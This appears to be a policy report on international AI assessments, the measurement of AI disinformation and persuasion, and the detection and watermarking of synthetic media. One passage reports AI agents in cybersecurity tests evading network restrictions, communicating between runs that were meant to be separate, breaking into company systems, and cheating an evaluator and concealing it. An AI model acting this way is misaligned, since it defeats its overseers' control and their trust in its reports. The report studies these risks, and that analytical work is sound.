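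The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* claims a broad consensus among the panel's members but does not require each of them to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which moved the text towards the centre. Such a text is hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it is also hard to use because people with very different views can sign the same cautious sentence.

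The panel warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". All its members could accept the word "may" even if half of them put the chance at 1% and the other half at 30%, but a government would want to know about that split. The panel is more useful when it makes a definite claim, such as that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

Bengio and colleagues also deal with uncertainty by including four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers can see a range of possible futures without the writers having to settle on one. The UN panel could go further and publish its members' anonymous estimates. In February, Britain's delegate asked the panel to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences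 of opinion.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of scientists describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that is ineffective or harmful, but if it waits for proof, the damage may already have happened. An assessment can show which claims rest on observed harm and which on laboratory tests or theory, though this does not remove the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, consider the evidence on harm from AI-generated media robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes largely from modelling and controlled experiments.

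The UN panel also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- **Productivity:** whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy.
- **Jobs:** what shape the effects on the labour market will take, especially for people early in their careers.
- **Chemical and biological misuse:** how far AI increases the danger from non-state groups, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.
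- **Environment:** how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, since nobody reports them in a standard way.
- **Supply chain:** the full effects of AI production, from mining and data labelling to discarded hardware.
- **Governance:** whether existing rules and commitments work in practice.
- **Individuals and societies:** how people's separate dealings with AI add up to changes in culture, civic life or social cohesion.

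The lack of evidence about governance makes the dilemma worse. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effects are rarely measured. A government can therefore be fairly sure that a danger is real and still not know which response would reduce it.

Waiting may not help a lower-resource country much either. The panel cited American data in which employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. If two rich countries differ this much, neither is a good guide to Uganda. The panel admits that economic studies are skewed towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Unless someone pays for studies of informal traders in Kampala, Uganda's government could wait ten years and still have no evidence of its own.

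### Publishing fast enough

A yearly report goes out of date quickly, since important changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The Safety Report's leaders therefore began publishing shorter Key Updates in October 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cybersecurity and human oversight. The second, published late that year, covered risk management. It found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). No update seems to have followed the February 2026 edition, which uses evidence published before December 2025.

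The delay matters when officials rely on the text. In September 2026 Carina Prunkl, one of its lead writers, helped present the findings at Daystar University in Kenya, where the government was validating a draft AI policy. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) repeats the figure of at least 700 million weekly users. The UN panel had put the number above a billion in July, though it may have counted differently. Some measures change faster. The panel reported that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 in nine months.

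The conclusions about loss of control show the same problem. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel found that a conflicting goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together in a real system.

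The two statements can both be true, because the panel uses a looser definition, under which humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and this activity did stop. But an official who had read only the February text would have underestimated the danger by September. The brief is also clearer than the July report, probably because it examines one documented case. It still does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is, and it relies partly on the two companies' disclosures, alongside an investigation by the evaluation group METR.

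The dates suggest that broad membership slowed the UN panel's creation more than its work. The UN spent eleven months negotiating the panel's terms and almost six more choosing its members. Once appointed, the members produced a report in under five months and a brief within about two months of the incident. A standing panel does not have to repeat this setup for each report, although its members' terms end in February 2029 and the next selection could bring new disputes. The smaller, more experienced Safety Report team took less time to start and had more thorough reviews, but it has not clearly been faster since.

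### Why the climate panel is an imperfect model

People often compare the new UN AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The IPCC also reviews existing research and avoids prescribing policy. It gives probability terms fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The AI panel could adopt this practice immediately, which would reduce the ambiguity of "may".

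Government delegates also approve the climate scientists' summary for policymakers line by line. Governments find it harder to disown a sentence they have approved, an advantage that neither AI assessment has. But line-by-line approval would be a bad fit for AI. It would have given every government, including the United States, a chance to weaken the wording. The climate process also takes five to seven years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be replaced.

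The climate and AI panels rely on different evidence too. Researchers in many countries can measure temperatures and compare climate models with public records. A few companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, and they can change a model's behaviour after scientists test it but before the findings are published. The climate panel also reports to governments that negotiate under a treaty, while the AI panel reports to a forum that cannot bind anyone.

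### Presenting the findings in Geneva

Reporters at the launch on 1 July asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because Washington had just restored foreign access to two Anthropic models. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to supply evidence. Ressa said that recommendations would come the following week in Geneva, where states would take part.

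The Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired on 6 and 7 July, seems to have produced little policy. It covered AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. The secretary-general, António Guterres, named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Participants stressed science-based collaboration, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD (2026), whose account records no commitments. A forum open to every government could hardly have written rules in a first meeting of two days, and having every government discuss the same evidence has some value. But keeping the scientific assessment separate from policy only works if someone eventually takes up the policy questions.

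In September, Guterres backed the panel's brief on the day it appeared and encouraged outside experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Finland and Norway called the same day for exploring a new international institution. The brief strengthened the case for one, though the two governments had presumably written their text before it came out. Trump rejected global control of AI in a speech to the General Assembly, as the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the preliminary report.

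### What lower-resource countries can and cannot change

Experts from lower-resource countries help write the UN panel's report, whereas they mostly advise on or review the Safety Report. This difference probably affects the content. The panel's preliminary report describes errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. "Smallpox" became "syphilis", and "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". A group drawn mainly from American and British institutions could easily have missed this example.

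Countries without a member on the panel can take part through consultations. The United Nations (2026) reports that written submissions for the Dialogue came from every UN region. The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account. Its website is in the six official UN languages, which serves ministries in Burkina Faso or Egypt but not officials in Mozambique who work in Portuguese, or most people who speak only a local language.

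Some governments expect more than a scientific panel can deliver. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, has long pressed for a fair role in shaping AI's future. The panel can document a shortage of computers or trained evaluators, but it has no money to provide either.

The panel's task is to synthesise existing studies, and most of those come from rich countries. A scientist from Burkina Faso can insist that the full report discuss informal workers, but the panel cannot cite research that nobody has done. Local research would help more than extra seats on the panel. In Kenya, Laban Ayiro, the vice chancellor of Daystar University, urged the government to include private universities in AI research, arguing that they have the infrastructure and expertise to contribute.

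## Measuring AI-generated disinformation across countries

Most research on AI-generated disinformation comes from rich countries. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025), written for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes the literature as centred on the global North. *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring, 2025), a study for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, found few comparisons between continents. Existing studies are also hard to compare, because "impact" may mean the number of fakes in one and a change in voting intentions in another.

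Researchers can measure how much synthetic content exists, how many people see it, whether it changes what they believe or do, and whether the existence of fakes makes people doubt true material (the liar's dividend). A high result on one measure doesn't imply a high result on another. For example, a country may have thousands of fake images that almost nobody opens, or a cloned voice recording that reaches half the voters without changing their views.

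| Question | Usual method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much exists? | Collect known cases, or classify a random sample of posts | Cases show who makes fakes and why; a random sample gives a rate | Collections miss what nobody reported; samples need platform data and a way to recognise AI |
| How many people see it? | Platform view counts, surveys, or volunteers who share their feeds | Separates a fake with millions of viewers from one with dozens | Companies hold the counts, people misremember, and private messages leave no public trace |
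| Does it change beliefs or behaviour? | Randomised experiments with later follow-up | Isolates cause from coincidence | Paid volunteers pay more attention than ordinary users |
| Does it make people doubt true material? | Show people genuine recordings, or survey them after a real dispute | Captures harm in places with few fakes | Hard to separate from older, often justified, distrust |

### Counting known cases

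Allen and Nehring gathered more than 100 cases from news reports, databases and earlier research. Their main table lists over 70, and they treat Russian operations separately. They sort the cases into six forms, which range from automated news websites to politicians who dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. In one German case, far-right demonstrators played a cloned version of the country's most popular television news programme, in which the programme apologised for spreading disinformation.

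The collection is a good catalogue of methods and actors, but its totals can't be used to judge whether Europe or Africa has the bigger problem. Allen and Nehring did not search social media themselves and learned of most cases only after the fake had become visible, so they would probably have missed any that stayed inside a closed group. Researchers in the European Union also have a legal right to platform data under the Digital Services Act, while those in Africa have no similar right. Entries also vary in size, from a single image to a whole set of websites. Allen and Nehring acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim a complete count, but they call their cases representative, which is hard to accept when journalists' attention determined which ones they could find.

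Van Damme cites a larger count by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an independent scientific body, which found 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. India and the United States had 30 each, while Mozambique, Madagascar and Belgium had among the fewest. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so their equal totals may reflect press coverage more than equal activity. Van Damme names thin coverage and low internet use as likely reasons for the small counts elsewhere. The OECD's incident monitor has the same bias.

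Definitions also differ. Van Damme describes all 215 incidents as disinformation, but the IPIE also recorded constructive uses, which made up 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates. (A later table in the same report gives the total as 251 without explanation.) Researchers at the Knight Institute reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no deceptive intent in 39. Counting every use of AI as disinformation could therefore double the apparent amount of disinformation.

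The CIVICUS report's most useful finding for lower-resource countries is that cheapfakes, manipulated narratives and coordinated fake accounts remain the most common threats across the global South. In Namibia, for example, cheapfakes were used to question whether Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now president, was fit for office as a woman. The finding is plausible, since anyone with a phone can put a false caption on an old video. But it rests on published research, interviews and four country studies, and no one has counted cheapfakes and deepfakes by the same method in each country. The report also dates from 2025, and AI video has become cheaper and more realistic since. If the finding still holds, a study of AI-generated content alone would miss most of the deception in a country like Namibia.

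### How many people see it

Exposure is the hardest thing for outsiders to measure. Van Damme reports that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during the 2024 elections. The other large platforms published no comparable figures. Meta's figure covers only items that fact-checkers examined, so it does not show what share of the misleading posts people saw were AI-generated. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and some countries have very few of them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that only one organisation in Sudan takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme.

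Counting pieces of disinformation can give a badly misleading picture of its reach. Suppose a country has 100 political deepfakes, of which 99 get 1,000 views each and one gets 5 million. Removing the 99 would cut the number of deepfakes by 99% but views by only about 2%. A government that judged a platform by how many deepfakes it deleted would reward it for this, even though almost all the views came from the one that remained.

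View counts don't measure attention. Someone who scrolls past a video and someone who watches it three times may both add to its count, depending on the platform's rules. Because each platform sets its own rules for counting views, a combined total for TikTok, Facebook and X has no clear meaning.

### AI against expert persuaders

Experiments on persuasion have advanced further than studies of exposure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a position on one of ten British policy questions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was an AI model or a person.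 A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control group | Extra points for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

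The expert debaters chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Before the second experiment, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

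The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well.

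The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. A propagandist who lets a model invent evidence therefore seems to face little penalty for it in a live conversation.

But most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

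These experiments measure the effects of written arguments more than deception by synthetic media. Van Damme describes a Dutch experiment that came closer to measuring such deception. The researcher Michael Hameleers showed people videos faked so that a conservative politician appeared to give a radical speech against immigrants. On average, participants found the deepfakes less credible than the cheapfakes. The result dates from 2024, and better video might reverse it today, but it suggests that more advanced fakes do not necessarily do more harm.

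### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use, rather than in an argument that paid participants had agreed to sit through. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

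The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The 1-point figure is very uncertain, and the covert effect could easily be zero. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error of the difference between two of them would be roughly 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier opinions. The more important result is that the covert effect is very unlikely to be even half as large as the open conversation's.

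The experiment does not show why the covert effect was so small. Hidden arguments may persuade poorly, or participants may have seen few of them because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Which explanation is right matters for countries at war or in a disputed election, where people may ask a chatbot political questions every day and the same hidden instructions would have far more chances to work.

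The average effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average change among them. If 5% of voters had one conversation like those in Hackenburg's experiments, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and by about 0.1 points ten months later. If half of voters had one shortly before an election, the initial change would be over 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, and that few people outside a paid survey spend 14 minutes arguing about policy by text.

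Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can buy the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise distinguishes the ability to persuade from real influence. They are probably right that elections so far show no signs of superhuman persuasion. But a change of a point or two would be very hard to see in an election result, and nobody has the exposure data to look for it properly, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

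### Whose opinions the experiments measured

Hackenburg's experiments used British topics and English-speaking adults from the online panel Prolific, who presumably lived in Britain. The abstract of the covert experiment does not name a country. Earlier experiments with voters covered the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a partisan chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, while opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one in 25 respondents in the United States changed their stated vote, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland.

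So the effect was more than twice as large in some wealthy democracies as in others. One reason may be that American voters held firmer views about two very famous candidates. How much of the effect lasts also seems to vary, although the studies measured this on different questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study, found that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month, and Vanguard reports one third for the United States.

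None of these results comes from a lower-resource country, and it is unclear whether models would be more or less persuasive there. Models write less fluently in Hausa or Tigrinya, which should make them less persuasive. But if a model's advantage comes from the volume of its claims, that advantage may be larger where readers have few independent sources to check them against. The cost of internet access also limits how many people could have such a conversation.

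Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of Hackenburg's team, measured behaviour such as signing petitions. The researchers found that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information, which change attitudes most, are less effective at prompting action. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss a campaign meant to start street protests.

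### Fakes and doubt in Sudan

Mohamed's study is one of the few on how the public reacts to deepfakes during a war. Fighting began in April 2023 between Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group under General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Most of the disinformation was invented text and material taken out of context, but there were a few AI fakes, including recordings that cloned the voice of the former president, Omar al-Bashir. In March 2024 someone made a fake recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians and openly declared it AI-generated. People later shared it as genuine, and national television helped to spread it.

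Mohamed analysed the most-liked comments under two posts on X. In one, from March 2024, the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording that he said was of al-Burhan ordering an attack on civilians. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because few of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. Mohamed assigned each distrustful comment one to three reasons. Of all the reasons, 37% were about Gould as a source, 19.2% were about the facts of the post, and only 10.3% were about AI. In another 16.4%, people rejected Gould's interpretation without questioning the recording, and some of them defended the order that the fake al-Burhan had given.

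The percentages match a total of 146 reasons across 87 distrustful comments, so about 24 commenters fall in that last group. Counting the ten who trusted the post, roughly a third of all commenters either accepted a fake recording or left it unchallenged, which the headline figure of 82.1% does not show. Mohamed concludes that many people resisted the fake because it did not suit their politics, and that one designed to suit them might persuade many more.

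In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of his conversation with two others was AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his claim, 2.9% were uncertain and 1.9% believed him, so he gained almost no liar's dividend on X. Many commenters argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. They were right, but this argument becomes weaker as AI models improve.

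Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that every new video of him was fake. Beam Reports later questioned people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had since seen a video of him, 52.6% believed it was real and 47.4% rejected it or were unsure. Many Sudanese wanted him dead, as punishment or in the hope that his death would end the war. Mohamed calls a case like this a perceived deepfake, to distinguish it from a politician's deliberate lie. Much of the doubt came from the public itself, when very few real deepfakes were in circulation.

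These numbers come from popular comments on X, which do not represent Sudanese opinion, since people who comment tend to be more political than those who only read, and WhatsApp groups carry much of the country's disinformation. Mohamed removed comments with profanity and does not mention a second, independent coder. The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison, because Mohamed listed a post with authentic footage among those to study but reported no results for it. If 80% of commenters had also distrusted the authentic footage, the 82.1% who distrusted the fake would show general suspicion rather than an ability to tell the two apart.

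Controlled experiments can fill that gap. For a 2024 paper that Mohamed cites, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly did not help when it was a video. Convincing AI video may since have made real footage easier to dismiss. Ardol's case, which involved audio in another country, is consistent with the American result, but one politician with a poor reputation is weak confirmation.

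### From individual doubt to "shared reality"

In its July report, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI-generated content is eroding people's "shared reality". But the panel also listed the link between effects on individuals and effects on society among the questions it could not yet answer with confidence. A government that quotes only the warning to its parliament will overstate the panel's findings.

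Effects on a whole society are difficult to infer from experiments that measure what happens to one person after one conversation. In a society, people talk to one another afterwards, rival campaigns partly cancel out, and fact-checkers and journalists respond. Small effects on individuals could still add up if the same few chatbots pushed millions of people in one direction, and material that is highly persuasive in an experiment could have no effect if nobody saw it. The Sudanese case also suggests that people can stop agreeing on basic facts, dividing along existing political lines, with hardly any synthetic media.

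To test the panel's warning, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years, including whether they accept well-documented events and genuine recordings. No country is without AI, so the best comparison is probably between places where synthetic media spread early and places where it spread late, while allowing for wars, elections and the state of the press. Until someone does this, the erosion of shared reality is a reasonable hypothesis supported by suggestive evidence.

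### A study that could compare countries

To produce results that can be compared across countries, a study could record whether AI made or altered each item and, as a separate question, whether the item deceives. This would distinguish cheapfakes, which deceive without AI, from AI satire that doesn't deceive, and avoid the confusion in the 2024 counts. Researchers would count all copies of an item as one case and record its views separately. Teams in every country would first code the same few hundred items and publish how often they disagreed, much as the Network's members compared their graders.

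To estimate how common synthetic posts are, the teams need random samples instead of lists of famous fakes. They could sample political posts in proportion to views, so that a post with ten times the views is ten times as likely to be chosen. The share of synthetic posts in the sample then estimates their share of all views of political posts. With 10,000 posts and a true share of 1%, the estimate would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000 posts, the range widens to about 0.4–1.6%, too wide to distinguish a country at 1% from one at 1.5%.

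That plan depends on data that platforms withhold in most countries. One way around this is to use the same method in every country, one that works even where researchers have the least access. Each team would recruit volunteers from a random sample of households to share what appears in their feeds. In the EU, researchers could also get platform data and check how far the volunteers' feeds differ from it. They could then estimate the likely error elsewhere, though volunteers in Khartoum may differ from volunteers in Berlin.

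Collecting private messages requires the same consent. Volunteers could share messages that had already circulated widely, with names and numbers removed on their own phones before sending. Tiplines, where people forward suspicious messages, cost less, and Brazil's election authority has run one with WhatsApp. But they collect messages people already doubt, so they would miss the most successful fakes. Fakes also spread by radio and word of mouth, and only in-person or telephone surveys would catch those.

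Language choices affect every stage. If a team translates an English questionnaire word for word, the results may reflect the translation, as the Network's testers found with their prompts. Each country should include at least one low-resource language, and native speakers should write the local examples and judge the local posts, since detection tools are often weaker in such languages. Behaviour also needs local interpretation. Van Damme cites research in six African countries which found that people in Zimbabwe see sharing political information as an act of courage, whereas South Africans feel less need to share it. The same number of shares would therefore mean different things in the two countries.

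The experimental part should always include genuine recordings. Its main result would be the share of people who accept real items minus the share who accept fakes. A media literacy course that made people reject everything would score zero on this measure, though it would look like a success in a test that used only fakes. Some participants would also see a politician's denial beside a genuine recording, to measure the liar's dividend directly.

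Such a study could not reliably detect effects as small as 1 percentage point. For a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Asking people's views beforehand might halve that number, but even that many would be beyond most budgets. A 5-point difference needs about 1,600 per group. The teams should therefore state in advance that they are looking for effects of about 5 points, and should not report a failure to find one as proof of no effect.

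Realism and consent conflict in these experiments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed material from a field experiment in which covert AI accounts argued with Reddit users who had not agreed to take part. The researchers who ran the experiment decided not to publish their results after a public backlash. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes voter experiments in which participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the side it argued for and debriefed participants afterwards. These safeguards may weaken the effect a little, but a multi-country study should adopt them, particularly where an election could turn violent. Mohamed adds that researchers must keep their test fakes out of circulation.

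Ownership of the data matters most where politics is dangerous. Sudanese law punishes some online disinformation with four years in prison, flogging or both, so prosecutors could use a record of who shared which rumour as evidence. Local ownership should therefore mean control by an independent university or fact-checking group that can refuse requests from its own government and from foreign partners. That group would keep the raw messages and give partners coded results without names. Even Hackenburg's well-funded British team withholds most of its transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. The local group should also help choose the questions and publish first in local languages, so that people in the country can challenge the findings before foreign officials act on them.

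## Detecting and labelling synthetic media in many languages

To count, label or debunk AI-made posts, people first have to establish that AI made them. A detector searches a finished file for signs that AI generated it. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its own output. Provenance data is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. None of these tools shows whether the content is true. A cheapfake, such as an old video with a false caption, will usually pass a detector and a watermark check.

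| Tool | What developers must do | What platforms must do | What phones must do | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Keep training it on new generators and more languages | Preserve file quality | Nothing | New generators, compression, unfamiliar languages |
| Watermark | Build it into the generator and let others check for it | Avoid processing that destroys it | Nothing | Open-weight models, rewriting or translation, developers who do not take part |
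| Signed provenance data | Sign every output | Keep the data on upload and show it to users | Sign each recording as the camera makes it | Stripped data, old phones, a signed recording of a fake |

### How detectors work

Developers build a detector by collecting genuine and AI-made files and training a model to tell them apart. The model learns small statistical differences, such as the marks a speech generator leaves in the sound waves it produces. It then gives each new file a score and flags the file if the score is above a threshold the developers choose. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

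Detectors are limited by their training data, so they may miss the output of new generators. Sharing also makes detection harder, because platforms and messaging apps compress uploads and each further copy loses detail. A suspected AI video of the president of the Philippines was of such poor quality that detection tools were useless on it, according to anlen and Wojciak (2025) in *TRIED*, a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS. In another case, a public detector correctly identified an AI image but labelled it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.

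Published scores can overstate how well detectors work. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews the main tests and notes that the compression and resolution of pictures in a well-known image collection gave detectors accidental clues. On deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that fell from near 1 to about 0.5 was guessing. Generators and detectors have both improved since 2024, so a buyer should ask for results on recent files from social media.

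### How watermarks work

A generator can hide a watermark in a picture by slightly changing many pixels, or in a recording by changing the sound in ways people do not notice. Text has no spare detail to alter, so a common method changes the choice of words. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from many candidates. Before each pick, a program uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at random and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by repeating the splits and counting the tokens from the favoured halves.

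Unmarked text should contain about 50% favoured tokens. In *n* tokens, the count varies around *n*/2 with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, so 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones, give or take 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain 130 or more. In a 20-token headline, the same proportion is 13 favoured tokens, and about 13% of unmarked headlines would have at least that many, so short posts cannot reliably carry this kind of watermark.

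Translation removes a text watermark. If someone has a model write propaganda in English and then uses another program to translate it into Swahili, the translation replaces every token, and the count of favoured tokens returns to about half. Image watermarks often survive compression, but heavy editing can destroy them.

Open-weight models are a larger problem because users run the software themselves and can usually switch the watermark off. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce the watermark, which is harder to remove, though further training may weaken it. They also have to decide who gets the key for detecting the watermark. If they keep it secret, fact-checkers depend on them for every check. Publishing it helps forgers remove the watermark, or add it to genuine material to discredit that material.

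### How signed provenance data works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, maintains the leading standard for provenance data. A signed record comes about in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down facts about the file, such as the time, the device or the use of AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
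3. It signs the facts and the hash with a private key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. Any program that edits the file in between should add its own signed entry.

If the hash does not match, someone altered the file after the last signature. If there is no record, the viewer learns nothing, and records are easy to lose or avoid. A screenshot does not copy them, platforms often discard them when re-encoding an upload, and someone running an open-weight model on a private computer need not create them. A valid signature can also mislead, because a signing camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake will correctly record that the footage came from a camera.

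Because of these gaps, participants at a 2024 workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, concluded that such credentials would work only if they were on all devices and platforms (ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*). That is hard to achieve in countries where most people buy cheap or second-hand phones.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a monitoring project runs a detector over 10,000 items, of which 200 (2%) are AI fakes. The 2% is illustrative, as the real share is poorly known and may be lower. If the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine items, it flags 180 fakes and 490 genuine items, so only about 27% of the items it flags are fakes.

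In a language outside its training data, the detector might catch 65% of the fakes and wrongly flag 15% of the genuine items. It then flags 130 fakes and 1,470 genuine items, and 8% of its flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of fakes, *c* the share of fakes caught and *w* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, the share of correct flags is:

*pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*]

Genuine items outnumber fakes by 49 to 1 here, so even a modest error rate on genuine items makes most flags false. Suppose a small fact-checking team needs half an hour per flagged item. In the familiar language, it would spend about 335 hours checking 670 flags, or nearly two hours for each fake it found. In the unfamiliar one, it would spend 800 hours on 1,600 flags, or more than six hours per fake, and the detector would still miss 70 fakes. Three people could take more than a month to check those 1,600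 flags and finish after the election.

The team would probably do better to use the detector only on files that are spreading fast and that somebody already has reason to doubt. If 40 of 100 such files are fake, 92% of the flags are right in the familiar language. In the unfamiliar language 74% are right, which is too low for the team to publish a verdict based on a flag alone.

Watermark checks waste far less time because evaluators can set the false alarm rate very low. At one false alarm in 50,000, the 9,800 genuine items would probably produce none. If a quarter of the 200 fakes carried a readable watermark, the team would find those 50 with little extra work. The check would miss the other 150, which might well be the work of the most determined propagandists.

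### Synthetic speech in six Asian languages

*Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) examines how much worse detectors of synthetic speech perform in a new language. The researchers built SEA-CF, a benchmark in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. They passed public recordings of real speakers through neural audio codecs, programs that turn speech into a compact code and rebuild the sound from it. Many new speech generators also use these codecs, so the rebuilt recordings carry marks similar to those in generated speech. The words and the speaker stay the same, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising the topic or the voice.

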